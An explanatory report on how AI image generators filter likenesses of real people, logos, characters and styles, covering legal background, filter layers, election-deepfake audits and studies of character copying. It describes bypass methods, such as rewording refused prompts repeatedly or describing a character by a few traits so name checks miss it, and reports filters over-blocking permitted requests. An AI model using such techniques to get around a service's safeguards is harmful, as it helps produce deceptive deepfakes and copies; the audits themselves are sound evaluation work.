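# Likeness and brand filters in AI image generators: how well they work and how they are evaded

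## What do these filters protect, and how do they work?

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt, and often from an uploaded picture too. Most people use one through a hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers, so the provider receives every request and result. People make 4 billion images a week with tools from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

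AI image generators can put a real person into a scene that never happened, or copy a logo, a cartoon character or a living painter's style. Companies use filters to limit this. A person's likeness is their recognisable appearance in any picture, and a likeness filter is any check meant to stop or limit pictures of identifiable real people. A brand filter is any check meant to stop copies of logos, protected characters or a named artist's style. The law treats likenesses, logos, characters and artistic styles quite differently.

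### Likeness, logo, character, style

In the United States, state law mainly governs the use of a person's likeness, and the older part of that law concerns privacy. Under the "false light" rule, people can sue someone who publicises a falsehood about them that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, if the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In its July 2024 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, the U.S. Copyright Office judged this rule well suited to sexual deepfakes but poorly suited to pictures that are merely untrue. A related privacy rule forbids using someone's identity without permission for one's own benefit, though several states apply it only to commercial uses.

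The right of publicity grew out of that second rule. It lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and most states now recognise it, though its scope varies widely. It can cover more than a person's face, including imitations that a filter looking for faces would miss. One federal appeals court let the game-show presenter Vanna White bring a claim over a robot in a long gown and blonde hair that turned letters on a set like hers, although nobody had used her name or picture.

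The Copyright Office concluded that this patchwork leaves gaps and recommended a federal law to protect everyone, famous or not, against replicas realistic enough to pass for authentic. Under its proposal, people would be liable for distributing a replica but not for making one. A filter acts when an image is created, so it can block images that the proposed law would not cover unless they were distributed.

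Logos are protected by trademark law, which covers signs that tell buyers which company is responsible for a product. The usual legal question is whether someone's use of the sign in trade would confuse buyers. Drawing a famous logo on a friend's birthday card is therefore legally very different from printing it on counterfeit shoes, even if the two images are identical. Characters fall mainly under copyright, which protects the particular way an author has drawn or written something. A character can also be a trademark if a company uses it to identify its goods.

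Copyright does not protect an artist's style as a separate element of a work. The statute excludes ideas and methods, and the Copyright Office added that a style is hard to define apart from the works that show it. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued to the Office that later artists should stay free to build on existing styles. Trademark protects signs of commercial origin, and a way of handling paint or drawing eyes is not normally one. People who speak loosely of a "trademarked style" often mean a company's characters, logo or distinctive packaging, each of which may well have its own protection.

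Artists still have some legal remedies. Copyright law may apply when a picture made "in the style of" someone reproduces protected parts of a particular work. Federal unfair competition law can apply when a seller passes off an imitation as the artist's own, and publicity law may help where a style is closely identified with one performer. The Office thought these remedies might be enough for now and left style out of its proposed law.

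Companies' rules follow these legal lines only loosely. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator it had just added to ChatGPT, that it would refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist, which copyright alone would not require. Google Cloud, Google's arm for business customers, publishes a table of the categories its image filters detect. The table includes celebrities but has no category for logos, characters or styles.

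### From words to a picture

An image generator learns from a huge number of captioned pictures. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until certain words go with certain visual patterns. A diffusion model, such as OpenAI's older DALL·E series, starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model, such as the one in GPT-4o, builds the picture in small pieces, predicting each from the prompt and the pieces already made, much as a chat model predicts the next word. An uploaded picture is encoded in a similar way and guides the result alongside the words, so a face can carry over from a photograph without anyone typing a name. Both kinds of model store what they learned about a senator's face in the same parameters as what they learned about other subjects,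 not in a separate list of people and products, so companies put most of their filters around the generator rather than inside it.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for a photograph of Senator Odalys Wrenfield raising a can of Plumfizz at a county fair. Neither the senator nor the drink exists, so no rule about likeness or brands prohibits the image. The request still has to pass through the service's layers of filters. Services differ in which layers they use, but OpenAI has used all the layers described below at one time or another.

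The chat model handles the request first and can decline to call the generator. It can use the conversation, so a stated plan to pass the picture off as news would count against the request, but there is no picture yet to check. The model also cannot reliably determine whether Wrenfield is real, since an obscure official, or one elected after the model's training ended, looks much like an invented one.

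The prompt check comes next, and it reads the request before any image exists. It may be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden), a list of blocked words or a larger language model applying a written policy. The check is quick and uses little computing power, but it works from words alone. In a post on Google's developer forum headed *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer reported that a request for a close-up of a man called John Smith, in a sharp suit, was blocked. The error code was one that Google lists for its celebrity check on prompts. Nothing else in the request pointed to anyone famous, so presumably the name triggered the block. A request for an image of Senator Wrenfield could be blocked in the same way if she shared a name with somebody well known.

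Checking the text prompt is not enough when a user attaches a photograph, because an innocent picture and an innocent instruction can combine to produce a harmful edit. OpenAI now analyses the picture and instruction together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

Some services then rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT expanded the user's words into a fuller prompt, removed the names of public figures and replaced branded objects with generic descriptions. Senator Wrenfield would probably have become "a politician" and the Plumfizz a can of soda. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a guide for business customers using the same generator, describes similar guidance against public figures and copyrighted or trademarked characters. Microsoft returned the rewritten prompt to the developer, who could see what had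 changed.

Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent OpenAI prompts that each named an American politician, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still did. The rest of the scene stayed close in meaning to the original. This kind of rewriter edits only text, so it cannot check the face that the generator will produce.

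Even when a filter removes names from a prompt, the generator may produce a real person's face. In a trial of an early DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the model occasionally drew public figures whom nobody had asked for by name, so a request for a fictional senator could produce an image that looked like a real one. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, and OpenAI's newer system cards list no separate step for removing names. Some of that work has moved into the generating system itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds. In the standard mode, 22.0% of the resulting images broke OpenAI's policy before any filter acted. In a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe ones, the figure was 6.7%.

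The output check examines the finished picture before the user gets it. It is the only layer that can catch a face the user didn't ask for, and OpenAI added one for public figures to DALL·E 3 after that trial. The check can recognise only people its builders have equipped it to recognise, so it protects famous people better than private ones. The picture also doesn't show whether the person agreed to be depicted. In a forum post about one of Google's video models, *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a developer reported that the filter blocked an artist's likeness even though the developer had a signed licence from the artist.

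In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the standard mode made 685 images that broke the rules. The image layer alone would have caught 598 of them, and the prompt layer alone 529. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%, and missed 27. If the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed about 20, so an image that gets past one layer is somewhat more likely to get past the other. These figures cover every category of forbidden content, and an automated grader decided which images broke the rules, so they are weak evidence of how well the layers catch likenesses or logos in particular.

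The picture of Senator Wrenfield now reaches the user with a provenance label, which marks where it came from. OpenAI attaches a record in an industry format called C2PA to the file and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, in the image itself. The label can help somebody establish later that the picture came from an AI service, if they have a way to check and think to do so, but it does not block anything.

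Last, the company can act against the account. It can base this on a pattern across many requests, such as fifty near-identical attempts at the same face, even if no single request stands out. It usually acts after the fact, when the images may already have left the service. It is hard to tell from companies' documents how often they take this step against people who break likeness or brand rules. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI mentions suspending accounts only in connection with biological misuse.

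### When the user runs the model

These protections all depend on the company running the generator and handling users' requests. When a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machine and change it. The developer receives no requests and has no account to suspend, and users decide whether to run any prompt or output check included in the download. The developer can still build protections into the model itself, for instance by keeping certain pictures out of its training data, but users can alter those too through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new images.

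A company can also host an open model on its own website, with as many or as few layers of filtering as it likes. Greene and colleagues tested one such service, StarryAI, which ran a modified version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL. It neither blocked nor rewrote any of their 7,200 requests.

### Bypass or permitted image

A bypass means getting an image that the service's own rules forbid. An image the rules allow is not a bypass, even if it is unwelcome to the person in it. These rules can change. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to prevent any image of a public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow images of adult public figures in ChatGPT, subject to its other rules and to an opt-out for those who object, so an ordinary portrait of a sitting president was no longer a bypass.

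The rules can also differ between customers on the same day. On Google Cloud's video generator, only approved projects can generate photorealistic depictions of prominent people. Google's celebrity category for images covers only photorealistic pictures, so it excludes a cartoon of a politician, even though the cartoon is a likeness. Outsiders who audit a live service by testing it with a set list of requests need to know which rules applied to their account and whether they tested the app or the API, the connection that developers use. OpenAI warned that DALL·E 3 could behave differently in ChatGPT and through the API.

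Rewriting requests also makes it harder to count how often filters work. A tester who looks only for refusals will record a rewritten request as a success for the user, but the picture may show an anonymous man at a podium instead of the person requested. Someone has to check the images to find out.

The opposite error is over-blocking, refusing a request that the rules allow, as with John Smith. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generator for both errors, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around its safeguards. With only the prompt and output checks, the system avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first score rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, the same change lowered the score for avoiding wrongful refusals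 only from 99.6% to 99.3%. How strict a service appears can therefore depend on the requests used to test it.

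## How often do hosted services refuse to depict real people?

Hosted services refuse much less often than they did in 2024, mostly because the companies changed their rules. In February 2024 researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, could not get ChatGPT to produce any realistic and misleading pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump. In late 2025 a new Google generator produced pictures for all nine requests involving public figures in a test by Chomnalez and Rubinson (*Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, 2025). Google had no published rule against drawing public figures, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that its filters failed.

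### From blanket refusal to opt-out

OpenAI built its DALL·E models to decline every request for a picture of a real person, including election candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the 2024 US presidential election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of five politicians (Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz), or more than 8,000 a day. The estimate is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of how well the filter worked, because OpenAI gave no matching figure for pictures that got through. A filter that missed one such request in a hundred would have let through about 2,500. OpenAI also didn't estimate how many of the rejected requests were for jokes or school projects.

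OpenAI dropped the blanket refusal on March 25, 2025, when it released the GPT-4o image generator and began allowing pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. According to the terms quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and would still block any picture that broke its rules on violence, hateful imagery, crime or erotic content. OpenAI expected the change to help with educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

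Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained the reasoning that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang argued that a company's staff should not decide what other people may create, partly because users keep finding good uses that the staff never imagined. Jang also thought that companies underestimate the harm of refusing. A broad ban always feels safest because the harm it prevents is easy to picture, while nobody sees the jokes and illustrations that people never got to make. Jang therefore considered it a mistake to demand that small everyday pleasures be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

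Jang argued that a rule protecting only public figures would be unfair because the company would have to judge who is important enough to deserve protection. OpenAI preferred an opt-out list that let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves.

The opt-out spares OpenAI that judgment, but the person depicted has to know that the list exists and ask to join it. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) offered the opt-out form to "public figures". For private people it had a different rule, that users may not edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI cannot tell from an uploaded photograph whether the person consented, so the rule depends heavily on the user's honesty. Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out in large numbers. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't give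 a count of those who have.

Commercial and political pressure may have mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* noted that Grok 3, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI, placed almost no limits on images, and that American politics had turned against content moderation. Jang mentioned neither. Both explanations could be true, and only people inside OpenAI could say how much each mattered.

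### Consent first, in Sora

Six months later OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to video, basing its likeness rule on consent. Its Sora app, launched on September 30, 2025, offered a feed of short AI-generated clips. Users could record a "cameo" of their own face and voice and choose who else could use it. Sora was supposed to block public figures who had not recorded one. In October 2025, ChatGPT would make a still picture of Vance at a protest, but Sora would not make the video. OpenAI explained to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) that very realistic video and audio raise greater concerns about likeness, misuse and deception.

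Dead people can't record cameos, and within weeks the family of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about Sora videos. OpenAI then promised stronger protection for historical figures. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that the company still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting dead public figures, but agreed that estates could ask it to keep a person's likeness out of cameos. So unlike living public figures, who had to opt in, dead ones could be depicted unless their families opted out.

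By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), people could see every video that used their character, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI had also started letting users animate photographs of friends and family if they first attested that the people pictured had agreed. It applied tighter limits to those videos than to characters. OpenAI withdrew Sora on April 26, 2026, so this consent-based system lasted just under seven months.

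### Google, Meta and xAI

Google loosened its rules later than OpenAI and with less explanation. In September 2025 Gemini, Google's chat assistant, refused a reporter's written request for a picture of Trump and replied that it could not create images of recognisable people, according to Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes unless you give it a photo*. Google released a new image model the next month, and Gemini then made realistic pictures of Trump, Biden, Musk, Taylor Swift and Andrew Cuomo, the former New York governor, in tests that CJR published.

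Google's rules for ordinary users now mostly concern what people do with a picture. Its general AI policy bans activity meant to deceive, including false claims about elections. Search Engine Journal reported that an update to the policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific, artistic and journalistic work, and for other cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Google also reminds users on its help page, *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, not to violate other people's copyright or privacy.

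The testers in CJR found Meta's and xAI's tools the least restrictive of the services they tried, and noted that xAI's Grok would also make sexually explicit pictures. In 2023, X, the social network through which xAI first offered Grok, advertised it as a "rebellious" model that would answer questions other AI systems reject.

### What the rules forbid in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The company separately bans impersonation, election interference and non-consensual intimate content. The system card for Images 2.5 classifies convincing deepfakes of real people, including political and sexual ones, as violations. Under these rules, an ordinary portrait of a senator is allowed, a lifelike photograph of the senator in handcuffs probably isn't, and a cartoon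 of the same scene probably is.

Filters struggle to enforce a rule like this because much of the information they need isn't in the picture. Whether an image confuses people depends partly on its caption and where somebody posts it. OpenAI also bans mass-produced campaign images for or against a candidate, but a filter usually can't detect from a single request that the user plans to make five hundred more.

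One recent rule avoids these problems by changing how the picture looks. In an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer requests for scenes of election interference, or scenes that might discourage voting, with a cartoon-like illustration. Users can still make a political point, and the result is hard to pass off as evidence. The ban on election interference also applies to cartoons.

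Two reporters tested ChatGPT's new rule within days and got different results. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, asked for a lifelike scene of ballot fraud involving no identifiable person and received a cartoon, which ChatGPT made realistic after a follow-up message. ChatGPT had refused a similar follow-up request from a reporter at CNET, another technology site, about a different polling-place scene. Gemini refused Pearl's original request. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, had told CNET that OpenAI wanted to add "another layer of friction". Two attempts are too few to estimate how often the rule works, but they show that similar requests can get opposite answers, which is a problem for any audit that tries each request only once.

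OpenAI's current policies also ban "unsolicited safety testing", so outsiders who repeated most of the audits below on ChatGPT without asking first would break them.

### The 2024 tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published the best-known early audit in March 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 requests about that year's presidential election and tried each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio (from the company behind Stable Diffusion), for a total of 160 tests. Half the requests asked for Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and the rest asked for scenes of election fraud or voter intimidation, usually with nobody recognisable.

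In the first round of each run, the researchers sent the request as written. In the second, they reworded it up to five times, either to get past a refusal or to make the picture more realistic, and kept the best result. Three researchers judged the pictures. A run counted as a failure if the picture matched the request and at least two of the three found it both realistic and capable of misleading people.

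By that measure the tools failed in 41% of runs. Midjourney had the highest failure rate at 65%, followed by Image Creator at 38%, DreamStudio at 35% and ChatGPT Plus at 28%. Only the candidate half of the test is relevant to likeness filters, however. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator produced no misleading candidate pictures, while Midjourney produced them in 13 of 20 runs and DreamStudio's overall score implies 6 of 20, for a total of 19 failures in 80 runs, or 24%. The tools failed in 59% of runs on the voting scenes, where Image Creator had the highest failure rate, at 75%. Its filter evidently responded much more to the people in a request than to whether the picture would mislead.

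Allowing extra tries raises the scores, and requiring realistic images lowers them. If each of six tries had the same independent chance of success, a total of 65% would need only about 16% per try, so Midjourney's score reflects what a persistent user would get and overstates what a casual one would. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, and its low score came largely from pictures too crude to fool anyone. A better generator with the same filter would have scored higher.

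ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Image Creator and DreamStudio all banned misleading content. ChatGPT Plus also banned pictures of politicians. Midjourney and Image Creator did not, but they banned content meant to interfere with elections. DreamStudio had neither rule. Midjourney later changed its practice, and in NewsGuard's August 2024 test it blocked every request for images of Biden or Trump.

In the same month NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested three generators on 20 false stories from its own database. Grok produced pictures that supported 16 of the stories, Midjourney did so for nine, and DALL·E for two. Not all the stories depended on a recognisable person, so the scores measure how readily each generator illustrated false stories, which depends only partly on likeness filters.

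### Tests after the rules loosened

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested likeness more directly in October 2025. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest, and published the results in CJR. The scene stayed the same, so the requests differed mainly in who was in the picture.

Grok allowed images of all fifteen people, and Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora made no video of anyone without a cameo, although Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, had used more elaborate methods to get around Sora's protections within a day of launch. The filters in Meta AI and Grok allowed images of Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but the generators produced somebody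 who didn't look like him.

ChatGPT's result is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's rules already allowed adult public figures, so the half it drew were not bypasses. The refusals might reflect opt-outs, caution about protests or over-blocking. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, because a refusal looks the same to the user whether the person opted out or the refusal was a mistake.

Chomnalez and Rubinson of NewsGuard tested Google's Nano Banana Pro soon after its release in November 2025. They chose 30 false claims that had spread online that autumn, five from each of six areas, including health, European politics and Russian influence operations, and turned each into a short standard request. The generator made a convincing picture for all 30 on the first try. Nine of the requests involved public figures, including Trump, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and the US health secretary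 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the generator depicted them every time.

One picture showed a real news presenter, although the testers had requested a cable news broadcast without naming a presenter, so only a check of the output could have caught it.

The depictions alone were not bypasses under Google's rules, because Google had no stated ban on drawing public figures. Publishing them to deceive voters would have broken its general policy on misinformation. Google asked to see the pictures and then did not comment.

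NewsGuard's latest result comes from the week before the 2026 US midterm elections. OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading falsehoods about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to the French edition of the report, *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The English edition describes the pictures as fake and disparaging. NewsGuard also reported 80% for Sora in October 2025, but that test covered false claims in video. The new result is more relevant to likeness filters because the requests were about candidates, and OpenAI has rules against convincing political deepfakes.

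OpenAI tested its main Images 2.5 model with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures, and reported that 0.35% of the political prompts resulted in a forbidden picture reaching the user. The published percentages are consistent with one failure in 282 political prompts, compared with three for Images 2.0. The rate was 1.64% in a mixed category that includes compromising depictions of real people, religious satire and other miscellaneous content. OpenAI did not report a separate rate for real people.

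An 80% failure rate and a rate below 1% can both be accurate if they count different things. OpenAI's grader judged that 90.4% of the political prompts produced a safe picture, and the filters blocked another 9.2%. The grader might have counted a realistic but invented scene with a candidate as safe if it thought the rules allowed it, while NewsGuard would count the same picture as a successful fake. The two teams also used different prompts and may have tested different versions of the generator. Publishing the pictures with the grader's verdicts would resolve most of this uncertainty. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, runs its own election tests. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated them on six generators in October and found, in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, that only OpenAI had really improved.

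### What thirty out of thirty can show

Nano Banana Pro produced 30 pictures from 30 requests, but that doesn't prove it never refuses requests of this kind. If it complies with a fraction p of such requests, and each request is an independent draw, the chance of 30 successes in a row is p^30.

If the true success rate p were 0.95, meaning the generator refused one request in twenty, it would still produce 30 successes in 30 tries about 21% of the time. With p at 0.80, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 800, so the result is very hard to reconcile with a 20% refusal rate. The lower limit of a 95% range is usually set at the rate where a result this extreme would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving p^30 = 0.025 gives p = 0.025^(1/30), or about 0.884, so 30 successes in 30 tries are compatible with a true rate as low as about 88%.

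Only nine of the 30 requests involved public figures. The generator fulfilled all nine, and the same calculation gives a lower limit of about 66% for the share of such requests it fulfills. From these nine requests alone, it might refuse up to a third of requests for public figures, though it probably doesn't, because Google had no rule requiring it to.

The same arithmetic applies to any percentage. A result of 80% is compatible with a true rate of 44% to 97% if it comes from ten requests, and 71% to 87% if it comes from a hundred. In NewsGuard's 2024 comparison, the range is 56% to 94% for Grok's 16 out of 20 and 1% to 32% for DALL·E's 2 out of 20, so the difference between them was almost certainly real. ChatGPT's "about half" of fifteen people is compatible with a true rate of a fifth to four-fifths. OpenAI's single failure in 282 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to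 about 2%.

These ranges account only for sampling error. They assume that the requests are a random sample of a larger set, but auditors choose theirs deliberately. Thirty well-chosen false claims may be harder or easier for a filter to catch than the requests propagandists actually send, and no formula corrects for that difference.

The table gives results for real people where the testers separated them, and marks the test where they did not.

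| Test | Service | Pictures obtained | Did they break the service's own rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, February 2024 | ChatGPT Plus, Image Creator | 0 of 20 runs each | No misleading candidate pictures to judge |
| Same test | Midjourney | 13 of 20 runs | Yes, a general ban on misleading content, though not on politicians |
| Same test | DreamStudio | 6 of 20 runs | Yes, a general ban on misleading content |
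| NewsGuard, August 2024 | Grok, Midjourney, DALL·E | 16, 9 and 2 of 20 false stories, not all about real people | Not scored |
| Tow Center in CJR, October 2025 | ChatGPT | About half of 15 people | No, adult public figures were allowed |
| Same test | Sora | 0 of 15 without a cameo | No pictures to judge |
| Same test | Gemini | At least 5 of 15 | No stated ban on public figures |
| Same test | Meta AI, Grok | 14 and 15 of 15, one a poor likeness in each case | Not scored |
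| Chomnalez and Rubinson, late 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 9 of 9 requests | Not by depicting the person; yes if used to deceive |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | OpenAI's new generator | 80% of requests | Probably, if realistic |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Images 2.5 | About 1 of 282 political prompts | Yes, by OpenAI's own grader |

### Should the rules be this loose?

The strongest examples in favor of permissive filters are people who would lose something under a blanket ban. In October 2025, Cuomo's own campaign released an advertisement that showed an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. A filter that blocks every politician would block those images too, although Cuomo plainly agreed to them. The same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, mocked Vance with cartoonish AI videos, as political satirists have long done with other tools. Teachers and documentary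 makers also have reasons to show historical figures in scenes that no camera recorded. Pearl noticed that Gemini would have refused a satirist as flatly as a fraudster.

Opponents reply that the pictures can lose the context that made them harmless, as when someone reposts a satirical video without its caption. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes attack ads this year that put candidates into invented and compromising scenes, and nothing requires the campaigns to disclose that they used AI. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in this election cycle. Most of those from Republican campaigns and their allies did not disclose this to voters, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia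 journalism professor who used to work in content moderation, worries that even open uses like Cuomo's get people used to something that will do serious damage when used maliciously.

People often have no say in whether they are depicted. When NewsGuard's testers asked for a false story about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, the generator added the name of the chain's chief executive, Julie Masino, to an invented social media post. Cracker Barrel said that neither it nor Masino had given permission. An opt-out list might have helped if Masino had joined one, but restaurant chain executives have little reason to expect that they will need to.

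Much of the disagreement is about photorealism. Satire, comment and teaching usually still work as obvious illustrations, but a forged photograph doesn't. That favours OpenAI's cartoon rule over a blanket ban or no restrictions, and it suggests extending the rule from scenes of election interference to any compromising scene with a real candidate. The extension would hinder satire that depends on looking real, as well as film-makers. It would also require a filter that can identify compromising scenes, and tests of the narrower rule already gave inconsistent results.

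There is little evidence about actual harm, and the 2024 election adds little more. Deepfakes did not play a large part in that election, and OpenAI saw no election-related influence operation win a large audience with the help of its models. Defenders of looser rules can fairly cite both facts, but ChatGPT refused to make pictures of the candidates throughout the campaign, and Midjourney had blocked Trump and Biden by August, so 2024 was partly a test of the strict rules. The 2026 midterms were the first US national elections after OpenAI and Google loosened theirs. Even there, the count of advertisements is weak evidence about the filters on hosted services, because a campaign can make its pictures with any tool, including one that has no filters.

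## How well are characters, logos and artists' styles protected?

Some hosted services reliably refuse requests that name a famous character. They catch far fewer requests that only describe one, and most barely cover logos. Nobody has a sound way to measure how well the filters work for artists' styles.

### Copying without the name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how easily generators draw protected characters and how well the usual defences prevent it. The study used 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa, Mario and Pikachu, from 18 studios and subsidiaries. It tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3, four image models that anyone can download (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF) and a video model, VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results come from Playground, which made the best pictures of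 the four downloadable models.

The first measure counts how many pictures contain a copyrighted character. The generator makes one picture for each character, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, judges each one. Scores run from 0 to 50, and lower is better. On 200 pictures that six of the researchers also judged, GPT-4V agreed with the majority 82.5% of the time. The score measures only whether a character is recognisable, and a court deciding on infringement would consider more than that.

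A generator that drew random objects would score perfectly on that measure, so the second measures whether the picture still shows roughly what the user wanted. For Mickey Mouse, for example, another model estimates the probability that the picture shows a cartoon mouse. The average over all 50 characters was about 0.75 when Playground received the correct names and 0.33 when the researchers replaced three letters in each name at random.

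Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the request named them, and about 24 when the request instead described each character's appearance in 60 words, without the name. Short lists of keywords also worked, and for some characters two everyday words were enough.

This happens because captions for pictures of a famous character repeat the same few traits. If nearly every training picture with a certain combination of traits shows one character, the model learns to draw that character by default for that combination. A comparison of several ways of choosing keywords, by He and colleagues, supports this explanation. The words that most often accompanied a character's name in a large public collection of captions generally triggered the most copies.

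Image generators can produce a protected character that the user didn't want, and a filter that checks prompts for names won't catch this if the prompt doesn't name the character. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named characters, but some descriptions still produced close copies. He et al. published examples of these copies but didn't report how often the filters failed.

### Rewriting and steering

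He and colleagues then tested two defences on Playground. In the first, prompt rewriting, GPT-4 rewrote each request using instructions that other people had extracted from ChatGPT, which may differ from the ones OpenAI used. Rewriting cut the number of copies from about 30 to 14. It tended to fail when the new text kept the traits most closely tied to the character, because the request then still described the character without naming it.

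The second defence, a negative prompt, works inside the generator. At each step a diffusion model predicts what noise to remove, once guided by the request and once by a second text that lists what to avoid. It combines the two predictions like this:

final = avoid + w × (request − avoid)

Here w is the guidance strength. With w = 3, which the researchers used for Playground, the model starts from the "avoid" prediction and moves toward and past the "request" prediction, covering three times the distance between them. This pushes the picture away from whatever the second text describes.

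| Defence on Playground v2.5 | Characters copied, of 50 | Match with the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Steering away from the character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, and steering away from "copyrighted character" | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting, and steering away from the name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewriting, and steering away from the name and ten related keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

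Each figure is an average of three runs. The strongest combination also cut copying from 33 characters to about 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, and from 34 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF. It worked less well on the video model VideoFusion, where it cut copying from 28 characters to 11.

The match score rose while copying fell, but the score only measures whether the image shows the general type of subject. A generic cartoon mouse can score well without satisfying a user who wanted Mickey Mouse, perhaps for a parody that the law allows.

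Steering also works only if the provider knows which character to avoid. Telling the model to avoid a "copyrighted character", without naming one, didn't help. The researchers therefore built a detector that asks a language model whether a request resembles a protected character. It caught 93.7% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary requests.

Most real requests are ordinary, so even these small error rates can produce many mistaken flags. If one request in a hundred described a protected character, then in 10,000 requests the detector would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 329, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. That would be a serious problem if the filter refused every flagged request. It matters much less here, because a mistaken flag only steers the picture away from a character the user hadn't asked for.

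### Fourteen generators in March 2026

The follow-up with the widest coverage is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), from Sony, which itself owns many characters and brands. The researchers sent 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, characters and logos to eleven commercial generators and three open-weight ones. Some prompts gave the name, and others gave only a description or a list of traits. The researchers recorded refusals, then used a vision model to check the pictures for anything recognisable.

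The three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused no prompts. Among the commercial services, Stability AI's three models refused about 1% of prompts and Google's Imagen 3 and 4 about 5%. Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 each refused 11%, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 refused 16%. Runway's Gen-4 Image refused 31%, and Amazon's two models refused 37% and 50%. Every generator still produced recognisable material for more than 10% of the prompts, and six of the fourteen did so for more than 40%.

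On average, prompts that named the subject produced a recognisable picture about 50% of the time, compared with about 27% for prompts that didn't. The three models from Runway and Amazon refused roughly 80% of the prompts that gave a name, and most of those they didn't refuse were for logos. On these models, naming the subject was no more likely to produce a recognisable picture than describing it.

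Filters can catch descriptions, however. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused more than 60% of the superhero prompts that gave only a long description or a list of traits, and GPT Image 1 refused nearly 40% of them. Amazon and OpenAI presumably use more than a list of names, such as an output check, but the error messages don't show which layer blocked the prompt.

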